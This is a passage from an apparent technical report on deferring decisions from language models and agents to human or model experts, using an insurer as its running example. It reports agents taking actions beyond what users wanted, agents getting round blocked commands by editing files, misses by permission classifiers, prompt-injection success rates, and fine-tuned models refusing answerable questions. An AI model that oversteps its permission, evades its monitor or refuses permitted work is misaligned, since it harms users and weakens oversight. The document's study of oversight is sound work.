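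Asking the model to state its confidence takes only a few tokens. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about court rulings, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When a question had no correct option, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models. Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 90% cut the wrong picks to about the level that a decision model achieved by vetoing answers, but finding such a threshold takes labelled data.

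Models also differ in how they use the confidence scale. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-option questions, found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was clearly more confident when it was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25%, the value for a pure guess, or 80% to 100% for nearly all its answers. With the Gemini model, every threshold between about 30% and 80% defers nearly the same cases, so an insurer could not adjust the deferral rate gradually to suit its staffing.

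*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrects stated confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the stated number to the actual chance that the answer is right. It then certifies a threshold as described in the previous section. It does this separately for each task because thresholds do not transfer, so the insurer would need new labelled cases when it moves from car claims to household claims.

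All of these signals concern only the model. To account for the clerk too, the insurer can feed the signals, the text of the claim and the model's answer, if there is one, into a separate classifier that predicts the gain from deferring. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that methods combining several signals performed well under most conditions, which supports using more than one input. The drawback is that this classifier needs labelled records. *L2D-Clinical* (2026), which studied deferral from a clinical text classifier to GPT-5-nano, lists the lack of such records at the start of a project as an unsolved problem. It also warns that each deferral to a cloud model sends patient data outside the hospital.

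### Before or after the model answers

Routing chooses who handles a case before the model answers, while in a cascade the model answers first. A threshold on token probabilities, agreement or stated confidence is always a cascade, because none of these signals exists until the model has produced output.

Suppose the expert is a larger language model that costs 10 cents per claim, and the insurer sends it 400 of its 1,000 claims.

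| | Small model costs 1 cent | Small model costs 0.1 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Large model handles everything | €100 | €100 |
| Routing | €46 | €40.60 |
| Cascade, one answer from the small model | €50 | €41 |
| Cascade, ten answers from the small model | €140 | €50 |

Routing is cheaper than a cascade at the same deferral rate, but a cascade can often choose better which queries to defer. If the small model costs 1 cent per answer, a cascade that takes one answer per query costs the same as routing when it reaches the same accuracy with 360 deferrals instead of 400. Ten answers cost as much as one from the large model, so a cascade that takes ten can't be worthwhile, whichever queries it defers. If the expert is a clerk whose decision costs €5, even ten answers from the small model add only 2% to the price of a consultation, so the insurer should always run the model first.

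*SATER* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared routing with cascades, using small models with 3 to 8 billion weights and DeepSeek-V3 as the large model, which cost 13.75 times as much per token. The cascades took ten answers to each question. Averaged over six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, routing reached a given accuracy more cheaply at low price ratios, while the paper's best cascades did better once the large model cost 25 times as much. Cascades had a clear advantage on mathematics. On factual questions, routing by a question classifier was more reliable, because agreement between answers was a weaker sign that they were right.

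A cascade also adds delay. With the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model and answers accepted at 60% agreement, the small model wrote 422 tokens on average before a question went to DeepSeek-V3.

The best-known early systems were FrugalGPT (2023), a cascade that used a trained scoring function to judge each answer, and RouteLLM (2024), which routed questions in advance, learning from people's preferences which ones to send to a stronger model. *When to Think Deeply* (2026) argues that routing in advance misses the most useful evidence in reasoning tasks, because the content and format of a quick answer can show that it is malformed or probably wrong. Its system writes a quick answer and then decides whether to release it or reason longer.

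Newer systems combine routing and cascading. After each answer, the system either stops or picks any other model to try next. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, reports that this beats routing or cascading alone and that success depends mainly on how well the system estimates answer quality. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) learns the decisions from the final accuracy and cost without separate estimates, much as direct training avoids the estimates in a plug-in rule.

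### How good are current routers?

Routers can help only if the models have different strengths, and leading models do. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), GPT-5 beat a Claude model and two Gemini models on six of ten test sets and tied for first on another. On one of the remaining three, it scored 15.8 while the Claude model and Gemini Pro each scored 34.6. These models are no longer the newest, but the example shows why the generally strongest model isn't always the right choice for the hardest questions.

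*RouterArena* (2025) ranked commercial and academic routers on accuracy, cost, speed and robustness. Microsoft's Azure router came first overall without leading on any single measure. The router in GPT-5 came seventh because it could choose only among OpenAI's own models, and the commercial router NotDiamond came twelfth because it often picked expensive ones. All fell well short of an oracle with advance knowledge of which model would succeed, mainly because they failed to identify questions that a small, cheap model could handle.

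An insurer that buys a general router still has reason to test it against a simple threshold on its own claims, because the router was trained on other people's questions, without any records of the insurer's clerks.

### Products that switch between models

Some providers already run such rules for their customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The router uses the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains it continuously on measured correctness, which responses people prefer and when users switch models by hand. Only measured correctness is directly relevant to the deferral loss, since users may prefer a well-written wrong answer.

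Fortune (2025) reported that after the change, customers missed their favourite models, developers complained of worse performance and many people blamed the router. OpenAI had planned to merge everything into a single model, and later that year it moved partway towards that. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.1 Instant decides when to think before responding, while GPT-5.1 Auto still routes each query to a model. In that generation, the rule was therefore partly inside the acting model and partly separate from it.

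Anthropic's API can switch a request between Claude models for safety reasons, using a rule entirely separate from the acting model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, safety classifiers can decline a request before the model writes anything or stop it partway through an answer. If the customer has enabled fallback, the API then passes the request to another Claude model. When one of these classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems, flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Unlike ordinary deferral, this moves the case to a weaker model, and it aims to prevent misuse rather than mistakes.

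Harmless requests can also trigger the classifiers. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, call the checks on Fable 5 deliberately conservative. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that most requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 will not run into them. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to show users when a switch occurs, after criticism of hidden switches.

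These switches affect any rule that a customer builds on top. An insurer that fitted a confidence threshold to Fable 5 may receive answers from another model, for which the same stated confidence can correspond to a different accuracy. Every response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so the insurer can keep a separate threshold for each model. It needs to check the name every time, because after a switch the API can send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour without marking a new handover. If the fallback model is overloaded, the insurer receives the refusal instead, and the simplest response is to send that claim to a clerk.

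### Training a model to decline

The nearest equivalent of one-stage training is to fine-tune a language model so that declining becomes one of its possible answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes an approach that adds a rejection token, closely resembling Mozannar and Sontag's "defer" output, to the vocabulary and trains the model to shift probability to it when uncertain. Other developers train on examples that end in "I don't know".

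To choose those examples, the developer usually asks the original model questions and notes which ones it gets wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes the standard test, which measures whether the tuned model still answers the questions the original got right and declines the ones the original got wrong. This procedure does not involve the expert, so it teaches the model to abstain but not to defer.

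Training also builds a fixed penalty for declining into the model's weights. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* points on average, so the model does best by answering whenever *p* is above 0.5. With a clerk who errs on 5% of claims and a penalty of 0.05 per consultation, the insurer would want the model to decline whenever *p* is below 0.9. If the model had a 60% chance of being right on a claim, it would answer under the developers' scoring but pass the claim to the clerk under the insurer's.

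Two published methods let the developer adjust the price of deferral. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) have the original model answer each training question, then add a "confident" token to its correct answers and an "unconfident" token to the rest. They fine-tune the model on these labeled answers but exclude the wrong answers from the training loss, so that it learns to mark them as unconfident without learning to produce them. At inference, the score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the total probability of both tokens, and the developer can set any threshold on it.

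The method therefore needs token probabilities as well as fine-tuning. If a provider returns only text, the insurer sees only which of the two tokens the model produced and cannot adjust the threshold.

Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the threshold in the prompt. They train the model in advance with instructions to respond at a given confidence level, from 0.1 to 1.0. For each question and level, the training answer is a correct solution if the model solved the question often enough in ten attempts, and a short refusal otherwise. An insurer could then change its deferral rate by changing one number in its prompt.

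### Fine-tuning compared with an added rule

Chuang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison across access levels. In their comparison, Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, could pass questions to Llama3-70B. The table shows the percentage of questions each rule had to pass on for the whole system to match the larger model's accuracy. Lower is better, and 100% means the rule saved nothing.

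| Signal | MMLU (57 subjects) | OpenbookQA (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it is confident | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the answer, model unchanged | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Probability of the answer, after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence token | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

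Overall, the unchanged model's token probabilities were no better than its stated confidence, so in this test a customer who could see only text was at no disadvantage. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference, but part of its effect is separate from deferral, because training on the subject also improves the small model's answers. The fourth row roughly corrects for this. The confidence token itself seems to account for most of the improvement on MMLU and MedQA, but it added little on the mathematics questions, where the rate fell only from 70% to 65%.

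These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the larger model had no training on the subjects and was therefore easier to match. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the science questions and tested it on MMLU, it had to pass 70% of questions to the larger model, against 39% after training on MMLU. This halves the saving, though they describe the loss as slight. An insurer whose claims differ from its training examples should expect a rate nearer 70%.

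Shen and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with separate classifiers that read only the question. Their score measures how much of a perfect router's advantage over random choice each method achieved. Averaged over the six datasets, the three fine-tuned models scored between 0.44 and 0.50, and the best separate classifier scored 0.27 or 0.28. But the classifiers were far smaller than the models they were paired with. The score also assumes that the large model answers every question correctly, so the comparison cannot show what happens when the same questions are hard for both models.

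Side effects on ordinary work can be severe. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The models were given 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and could consult a set of wiki pages. Of these questions, 300 were about features added after the pages' cut-off date, so the right response was to admit ignorance. The other 700 were answerable.

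| Model | Admitted ignorance on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 24.5% |

The Trust-Align models were about as accurate as the originals on the questions they attempted, but they scored badly because they declined more than half of the answerable questions. A deferral system would send the declined questions to an expert, so the result would be extra consultations rather than errors. Trust-Align 7B would have deferred about 670 of the 1,000 questions. About 400 of those were answerable, and the unchanged model scored 52.4% on them, so roughly half of those 400 consultations would have been unnecessary. Thakur and colleagues note that Trust-Align learned to answer only from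 the supplied documents, whereas their test also allowed answers from memory. An insurer that wants decisions based strictly on the claim file would judge it more favorably.

Abstain-R1, which was also trained to identify what information is missing, did much less harm. But it came with its own prompt, and the unchanged Qwen2.5-3B model abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions when given the same prompt. The prompt alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Fine-tuning added 12 points and reduced the share of answerable questions that the model attempted from 75.9% to 73.1%. That is a reasonable tradeoff, though Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this training, did as well on the unanswerable questions and attempted more of the answerable ones.

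Any change in training can also shift how often a model declines to answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning for reasoning lowers abstention by 24%. Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect without retraining. With no documents to consult, switching on extended reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 points across 13 models, and the reasoning models often wrongly stated that the item in question did not exist. An insurer that uses the model's own refusals as its deferral rule should therefore retest them whenever it changes a reasoning setting.

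### Leaving the main weights alone

Prompts are the simplest way to change when a model declines, and they work with text-only access, but they can also make it decline questions it should answer. Thakur and colleagues gave six models a prompt, taken from another benchmark, that told them to answer only from the supplied text. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under a prompt that let them use their own knowledge.

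Giving the model relevant documents did better. Averaged over 40 combinations of model and setting, supplying five wiki passages raised correct abstention from 17% to 56% and the share of answerable questions attempted from 91% to 97%. Letting the models search again when they judged the passages insufficient lowered correct abstention to 46% and barely improved accuracy. More related text seems to encourage models to answer from material that is only similar to what the question asks about. One model, asked about a creature missing from its documents, found the page on a different creature and treated the two as the same. For the insurer, attaching the relevant policy wording to each claim is probably worthwhile, but adding many loosely related files may make the model's refusals less reliable.

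Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. Chuang and colleagues used them, as did Shen and colleagues, who trained theirs on only four consumer graphics cards. An adapter still has side effects, because it changes the model's answers while it is active. But the developer can switch it off when someone must have an answer and there is nobody to defer to. Shen and colleagues note that a model trained to refuse is a poor choice in that situation, and they suggest keeping a copy without that training.

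In a cascade, fine-tuning can also make the small model defer sooner. After Shen and colleagues' full training, which included a stage that taught the models to prefer short correct answers, the average delay before Qwen2.5-7B passed a question to DeepSeek-V3 fell from 422 tokens to 13. *Gatekeeper* (2025) instead trains a small model to be less confident in tokens that it gets wrong, so that its uncertainty is a better signal for an ordinary threshold. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) comes closer to joint training because it trains the small model for its place in the cascade.

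The last option is to improve the expert and leave the acting model unchanged. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* suggests deferring a language model's uncertain cases to more specialised models. The insurer could train a small model on disputed accidents. Suppose this model errs on 25% of them, compared with 40% for the frozen model and 38% for the clerks, and has a consultation cost of 0.05. If the clerks still take type B, the deferral loss falls from 0.109 to 0.094, the same as the jointly trained system's loss in the earlier example.

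This takes many settled cases, and it works only if the claim files contain information the frozen model doesn't use. *Commit or Abstain?* trained a small legal language model on 42,509 labelled questions. The model chose the right court ruling 75.7% of the time, but only 61.3% in the version of the test that required it to recognise when no option was correct. A specialist trained on disputed accidents may need its own deferral rule, so that the cases it cannot settle still reach a person.

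## What changes when the model is an agent?

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. The insurer might let an agent handle a whole claim, from reading the file and writing to the garage to updating the record and paying the customer. The deferral rule then runs many times within one claim. Each action changes the cases that follow, and some actions, such as starting a repair, are impossible to undo.

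### Task, plan or action

The insurer first has to choose what the clerk receives.

| Unit | When the rule runs | What the clerk gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Once, before the agent starts | The whole claim | Nobody knows yet where the claim will become difficult |
| Plan | Once, after the agent has listed its intended steps | A list to approve or change | The agent may run into something the plan doesn't cover |
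| Action | Before each step | One email, edit or payment | Many interruptions, with little context for each |

People seem to review plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its requests to approve one action. I'd expect some difference because most single actions are harmless. But when Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

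These testers had none of their own files at risk, so engineers guarding their own systems may do better. But the decline during a session is a problem for any action-level rule. The formula for single cases assumes that sending one claim to the clerk has no effect on the others. If attention wears off, each unnecessary request makes the clerk worse at catching the next dangerous action, so the clerk's error rate depends on the deferral rate.

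### Counting the rest of the task

For a single claim, the best rule compares the model's and the clerk's chances of error. For an agent, it has to compare expected losses over the rest of the task. Write *hₜ* for everything that has happened up to step *t*. Let *Q_agent(hₜ)* be the expected loss from there to the end if the agent takes this step, and *Q_expert(hₜ)* the same if the expert takes it. With *c* as the price of a consultation, the best rule defers when

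$$Q_{\text{agent}}(h_t)-Q_{\text{expert}}(h_t)>c$$

Both quantities include future mistakes and consultations, which depend on what the rule does at later steps. A developer who wants the exact answer therefore has to work backwards from the last step.

Here are two steps from a claim, with invented numbers. A wrong decision on a claim counts as a loss of 1, and each consultation adds a loss of 0.05.

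| Step | Agent's error | Clerk's error | Eventual loss from a mistake | Gain, this step only | Gain, whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal summary | 20% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Tell the garage to start repairs | 10% | 6% | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The single-case rule would send the summary to the clerk and let the agent instruct the garage. The best rule does the opposite, because someone can correct a summary later, while a wrongly authorised repair leads to a bill and a dispute.

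Learning to defer for sequences of decisions began in medicine. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) criticizes earlier methods for deferring at each instance independently and ignoring long-term effects. It uses model-based reinforcement learning instead. The developer fits a model of how the patient's state changes and uses it to predict what would follow from the machine's decisions. The system defers early if those decisions could make the long-term outcome worse. This gave a better trade-off between outcomes and deferral frequency on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data.

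If the expert finishes the task after a handover, the rule only has to choose when to stop the agent, which is an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies this approach to a small language model that can hand over to a stronger one while still writing. The paper's rule keeps updating an estimate of the small model's chance of eventual success and weighs errors against additional computing.

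When the model is an agent, the timing of a deferral matters as much as the accuracy of the uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) says that deferral can recover the most before the agent commits to an irreversible action, and less as side effects accumulate. For example, an uncertainty score that correctly rises just after the agent sends a payment comes too late to prevent it.

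### Only one course of events is on record

With single claims, the insurer could show old files to a clerk and compare her answers with the model's. That doesn't work for an agent's records. Suppose the agent wrote to the garage at step 4 and the claim ended in a dispute at step 20. The clerk can say what she would have written, but not how the garage would have replied or whether the dispute would have happened anyway. The right label for step 4 depends on how the claim would have gone with the agent's message and with the clerk's, and the records show only the first.

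The shortage of feedback is worse than in ordinary online deferral. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a system sees an expert's answer only when it pays for it, but it always learns the correct outcome and can therefore tell how its own prediction would have done. When a clerk takes over a step from an agent, the insurer does not even learn how the agent would have done.

In a test environment, the insurer can go back to step 4 and let a clerk continue from there. Testing every step of a 20-step claim this way takes 20 extra runs, or more if chance affects the outcome. With live claims, the insurer can send randomly chosen steps to clerks and compare the final results. If a clerk's help at one kind of step raises the share of claims that end well from 80% to 85%, detecting this with the usual 80% power takes about 900 claims with help and 900 without.

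An easier method is to ask a judge whether each step looks sensible. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) did this for 100 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The environment gave no correct answers for intermediate steps, so GPT-5.2 labelled all 2,411 of them and marked 856 as wrong. These labels show which steps look wrong to the judge, but not whether an expert's step would have changed the result.

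Piatrashyn and colleagues used the labels to choose a measure of uncertainty, then set a threshold so that the small model would call a larger one about five times per task. If the small model's probabilities for its proposed action were too low, the larger model chose the action for that step instead. The table gives the share of the 400 household tasks completed when Qwen3-80B could call GPT-5.2, and the total cost of all 400.

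| | Household tasks | Cost | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Larger model takes random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Larger model takes uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| Larger model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

On the household tasks, deferring about 15% of steps matched the larger model at roughly a third of its cost. On the grid puzzles, deferral fell four points short of the larger model. Choosing steps at random gave 70% to 80% of the improvement, so the rule's choice of steps accounted for only the remaining 20% to 30%.

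The calls on household tasks also came mostly near the end. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model grows more uncertain the further it follows a bad course of action. A late call can still work in a simulated kitchen, but the insurer's agent may already have paid the customer.

### A 1% miss rate, 50 times

Suppose the rule misses 1% of the actions that need a clerk, and a task includes 50 such actions. If the misses are independent, the rule catches all 50 in 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, of tasks and misses at least one in the other 39.5%.

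| Miss rate per action | 10 such actions | 50 such actions | 200 such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

If misses are independent, keeping the chance of at least one miss among 50 actions that need a clerk below 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.1%. Actions that don't need a clerk don't count, so an agent that takes 1,000 steps, five of which need a clerk, has a 4.9% chance of at least one miss at a 1% miss rate. Real misses are rarely independent, because one blind spot can affect many similar actions. Without independence, the chance of at least one miss among the 50 could be anywhere from 1% to 50% at a 1% miss rate.

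A certified error rate per action doesn't give the insurer an error rate per claim. The per-action certificate is also less reliable than it looks. If the insurer collects 3,000 actions from 60 claims, the actions within a claim share a customer, a garage and any earlier mistakes, so the sample may carry little more information than 60 independent cases. Although the insurer could try 20 thresholds on one set of separate claims, it cannot do so on one set of recorded actions, because a different threshold leads to different later actions.

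A task-level calibration set consists of tasks run from start to finish with the rule switched on and an expert available, and each task counts once. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 5% of claims contain a missed action, the insurer needs 59 claims with no misses. It needs a new set of runs for every other threshold it wants to test.

### KnowNo and the worst step

The best-known early system with a success rate for whole tasks was KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built around an unmodified language model that plans a robot's steps. At each step:

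1. The model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model reads the list and gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold using 400 calibration tasks on which people had marked the correct option at every step, which took about four hours. They scored each task by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option, so a task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 scored 0.4. For a 75% success rate, they needed a threshold that slightly more than three quarters of the task scores would reach. All the correct options in a task reach the threshold exactly when the least probable one does, so the robot can apply it one step at a time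 without any information about later steps. Calibrating each step separately at 75% would give a success rate of only 42% on tasks with three independent steps.

This design also avoids the problem of unobserved outcomes. Every situation in the calibration tasks follows from correct actions, and a task counts as failed at its first wrong step, so nobody needs to find out what would have happened after a mistake. However, someone must be able to identify the right option at each step, which is easier for sorting food than for negotiating with a garage.

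Ren and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, and the instructions revealed only some of those preferences. The target was 75%. The comparison method kept adding the most probable options until their probabilities reached a set total.

| | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo (50 trials) | 74% | 58% | 92% |
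| Comparison method (50 trials) | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The robot met its target but asked for help in nearly every task. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so this doesn't predict how often it would ask in ordinary work. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, replacing the planning model with GPT-3.5 left the share of correct plans at 87% but raised requests for help from 67% of tasks to 86%. GPT-3.5 favoured some answer letters over others. As with single cases, a weaker model can meet the same guarantee by deferring more.

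The guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. An insurer relying on it would be assuming a lot, since the testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, certify success and deferral rates together. They run each calibration task to completion under every candidate setting, recording whether it succeeded and what share of its steps went to a larger model. They then use the *Learn then Test* procedure, accepting a setting only if it passes the tests for both success and deferral. For a set of questions that each take several searches to answer, 20 settings and about 190 calibration tasks require some 3,750 complete runs. That is practical when the expert is another model, but not when it is a person who has to stand by.

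Their certified floors were low, at 22% of those questions and 52% of simulated household tasks, with a cap of 70% on the share of steps deferred. If no setting passes, their system uses the small model alone, which keeps deferrals under the cap but no longer guarantees the floor. An insurer would instead want every claim to go to a clerk until some setting passes. They also found signs that long reasoning made the small model more confident in wrong actions, so it deferred too little. Stopping the reasoning once the intended action stopped changing reduced this problem, but detecting that moment requires the model's internal activations, which API customers don't have.

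### Permission classifiers in coding agents

The most detailed public figures on deferral rules for agents come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands. A permission classifier is a separate model that allows or blocks an action before it happens. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code, and interactive sessions on every plan now start in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

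Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that allow reading, searching and edits to files inside the project. Every other action goes to a classifier, which first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. In a session of 200 ordinary actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from 17 to about one.

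The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude tried something beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

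Anthropic later tested the classifier on the planted commands it had shown the 1,053 testers, and the classifier blocked 89% of the commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a study by outside researchers, found much worse results on 128 tasks whose purpose was clear but whose exact target, scope or risk was not.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases, 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
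| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,053 planted commands | 11% | – |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*: 160 actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*: all 253 actions | 81.0% | – |

The figures are consistent, because ambiguous tasks are where the classifier has to guess what the user agreed to. An insurer whose staff give the agent short, vague instructions should expect results closer to the lower rows. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the fixed rules let through. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. A rule that covers only some kinds of action leaves a frozen agent other ways to make the same mistake.

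OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or rejects, in place of the user, actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the closed area in which Codex works freely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so the reviewer never sees actions that Codex could already take without approval.

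### Checking the effect before it counts

Stricter classifiers don't solve the problem when the danger isn't visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it does only that, but in another, a file the command reads also contains instructions to delete the source code. Because the command is identical in both projects, no rule based only on its text can distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one, however well the rule is trained.

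Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without a network connection and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks with a harmful tool and 102 "safe twins" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

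| | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the approver could reduce harm only by also blocking most harmless commands. Wu and colleagues designed both the system and this test, which favours the system's strengths, and they ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's model. The improvement was smaller on SABER, a benchmark from other researchers, where replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced the share of harmed tasks from 14.8% to 10.0%.

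A sandbox can't undo an email or a bank transfer that has already gone out. The insurer could get part of a sandbox's benefit by holding the agent's emails and payments in an outbox for an hour while the rule checks them against the rest of the claim. They can still be cancelled during that hour, and the rule can use whatever the agent does in the meantime as evidence.

### A separate rule or the agent's own judgement?

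The alternative is to rely on the agent to notice when it should stop. On SABER, with no approval step, GLM-5.3-Flash declined or paused in 9.1% of tasks and caused harm in 19.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 declined in 1.0% and caused harm in 52.7%. An agent's own judgement can thus be fairly good or nearly absent, and an organisation with a frozen model has to accept whatever judgement that model has.

Wu and colleagues also tested an approach in which the agent sees a summary of its changes after each command and can undo them. On the tasks with a harmful tool, 35.3% ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper. In 36 runs the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those ended in harm. They conclude that the judgement has to come from outside the agent and before the change becomes final. Their comparison changes both the source and the timing of the judgement, so it doesn't show how much each contributed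 to the improvement.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, allows a cleaner comparison. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, tried 72 such attacks ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded when the model worked unchecked and 5.83% with the separate reviewer on. Against the latest Claude models, the rates were 0.09% unchecked and zero with auto mode. The separate rule prevented many successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Claude models resisted almost all of them without one. Anthropic commissioned and published this test, and the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, so the comparison between the two companies is less reliable than the comparison within each.

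The separate model is independent of the agent, but it has less information. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that they can't bias it toward approval. Including those messages and the results of earlier actions made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

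Unlike a permission classifier, the agent can also ask a question and carry on with the answer. This differs from deferral because the agent keeps control. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when instructions are incomplete, an answer would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points if the goal was unclear and by about 8 if background information was missing. If a restriction was missing, an answer would barely change completion but would raise compliance with the restrictions by 4.5 points. Questions therefore can't replace a check on forbidden actions.

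Frozen agents often don't ask when they should. In *LHAW* (2026), agents with incomplete instructions sometimes cut corners or removed restrictions, and they lacked reliable ways to notice missing information or to judge whether a question was worth the interruption. Training helps. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. An insurer that can't train its agent still has some influence over how often it asks through the harness, the software that runs the model and supplies its tools and instructions. In *AM-Bench*, how often agents asked varied substantially with the harness. The insurer could also train a separate module to ask the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) separates asking from acting in software tasks to measure the quality of the questions on their own, and the same arrangement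 would leave the acting model frozen.

None of these tests gives an agent and a separate rule the same information at the same moment, but the measured weaknesses still suggest how an insurer could divide the work. The agent should ask about unclear goals before it starts, when asking takes little effort and the answer is most useful. A separate rule should check payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, where the agent's own misjudgements have done the most damage.

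### Resuming after an intervention

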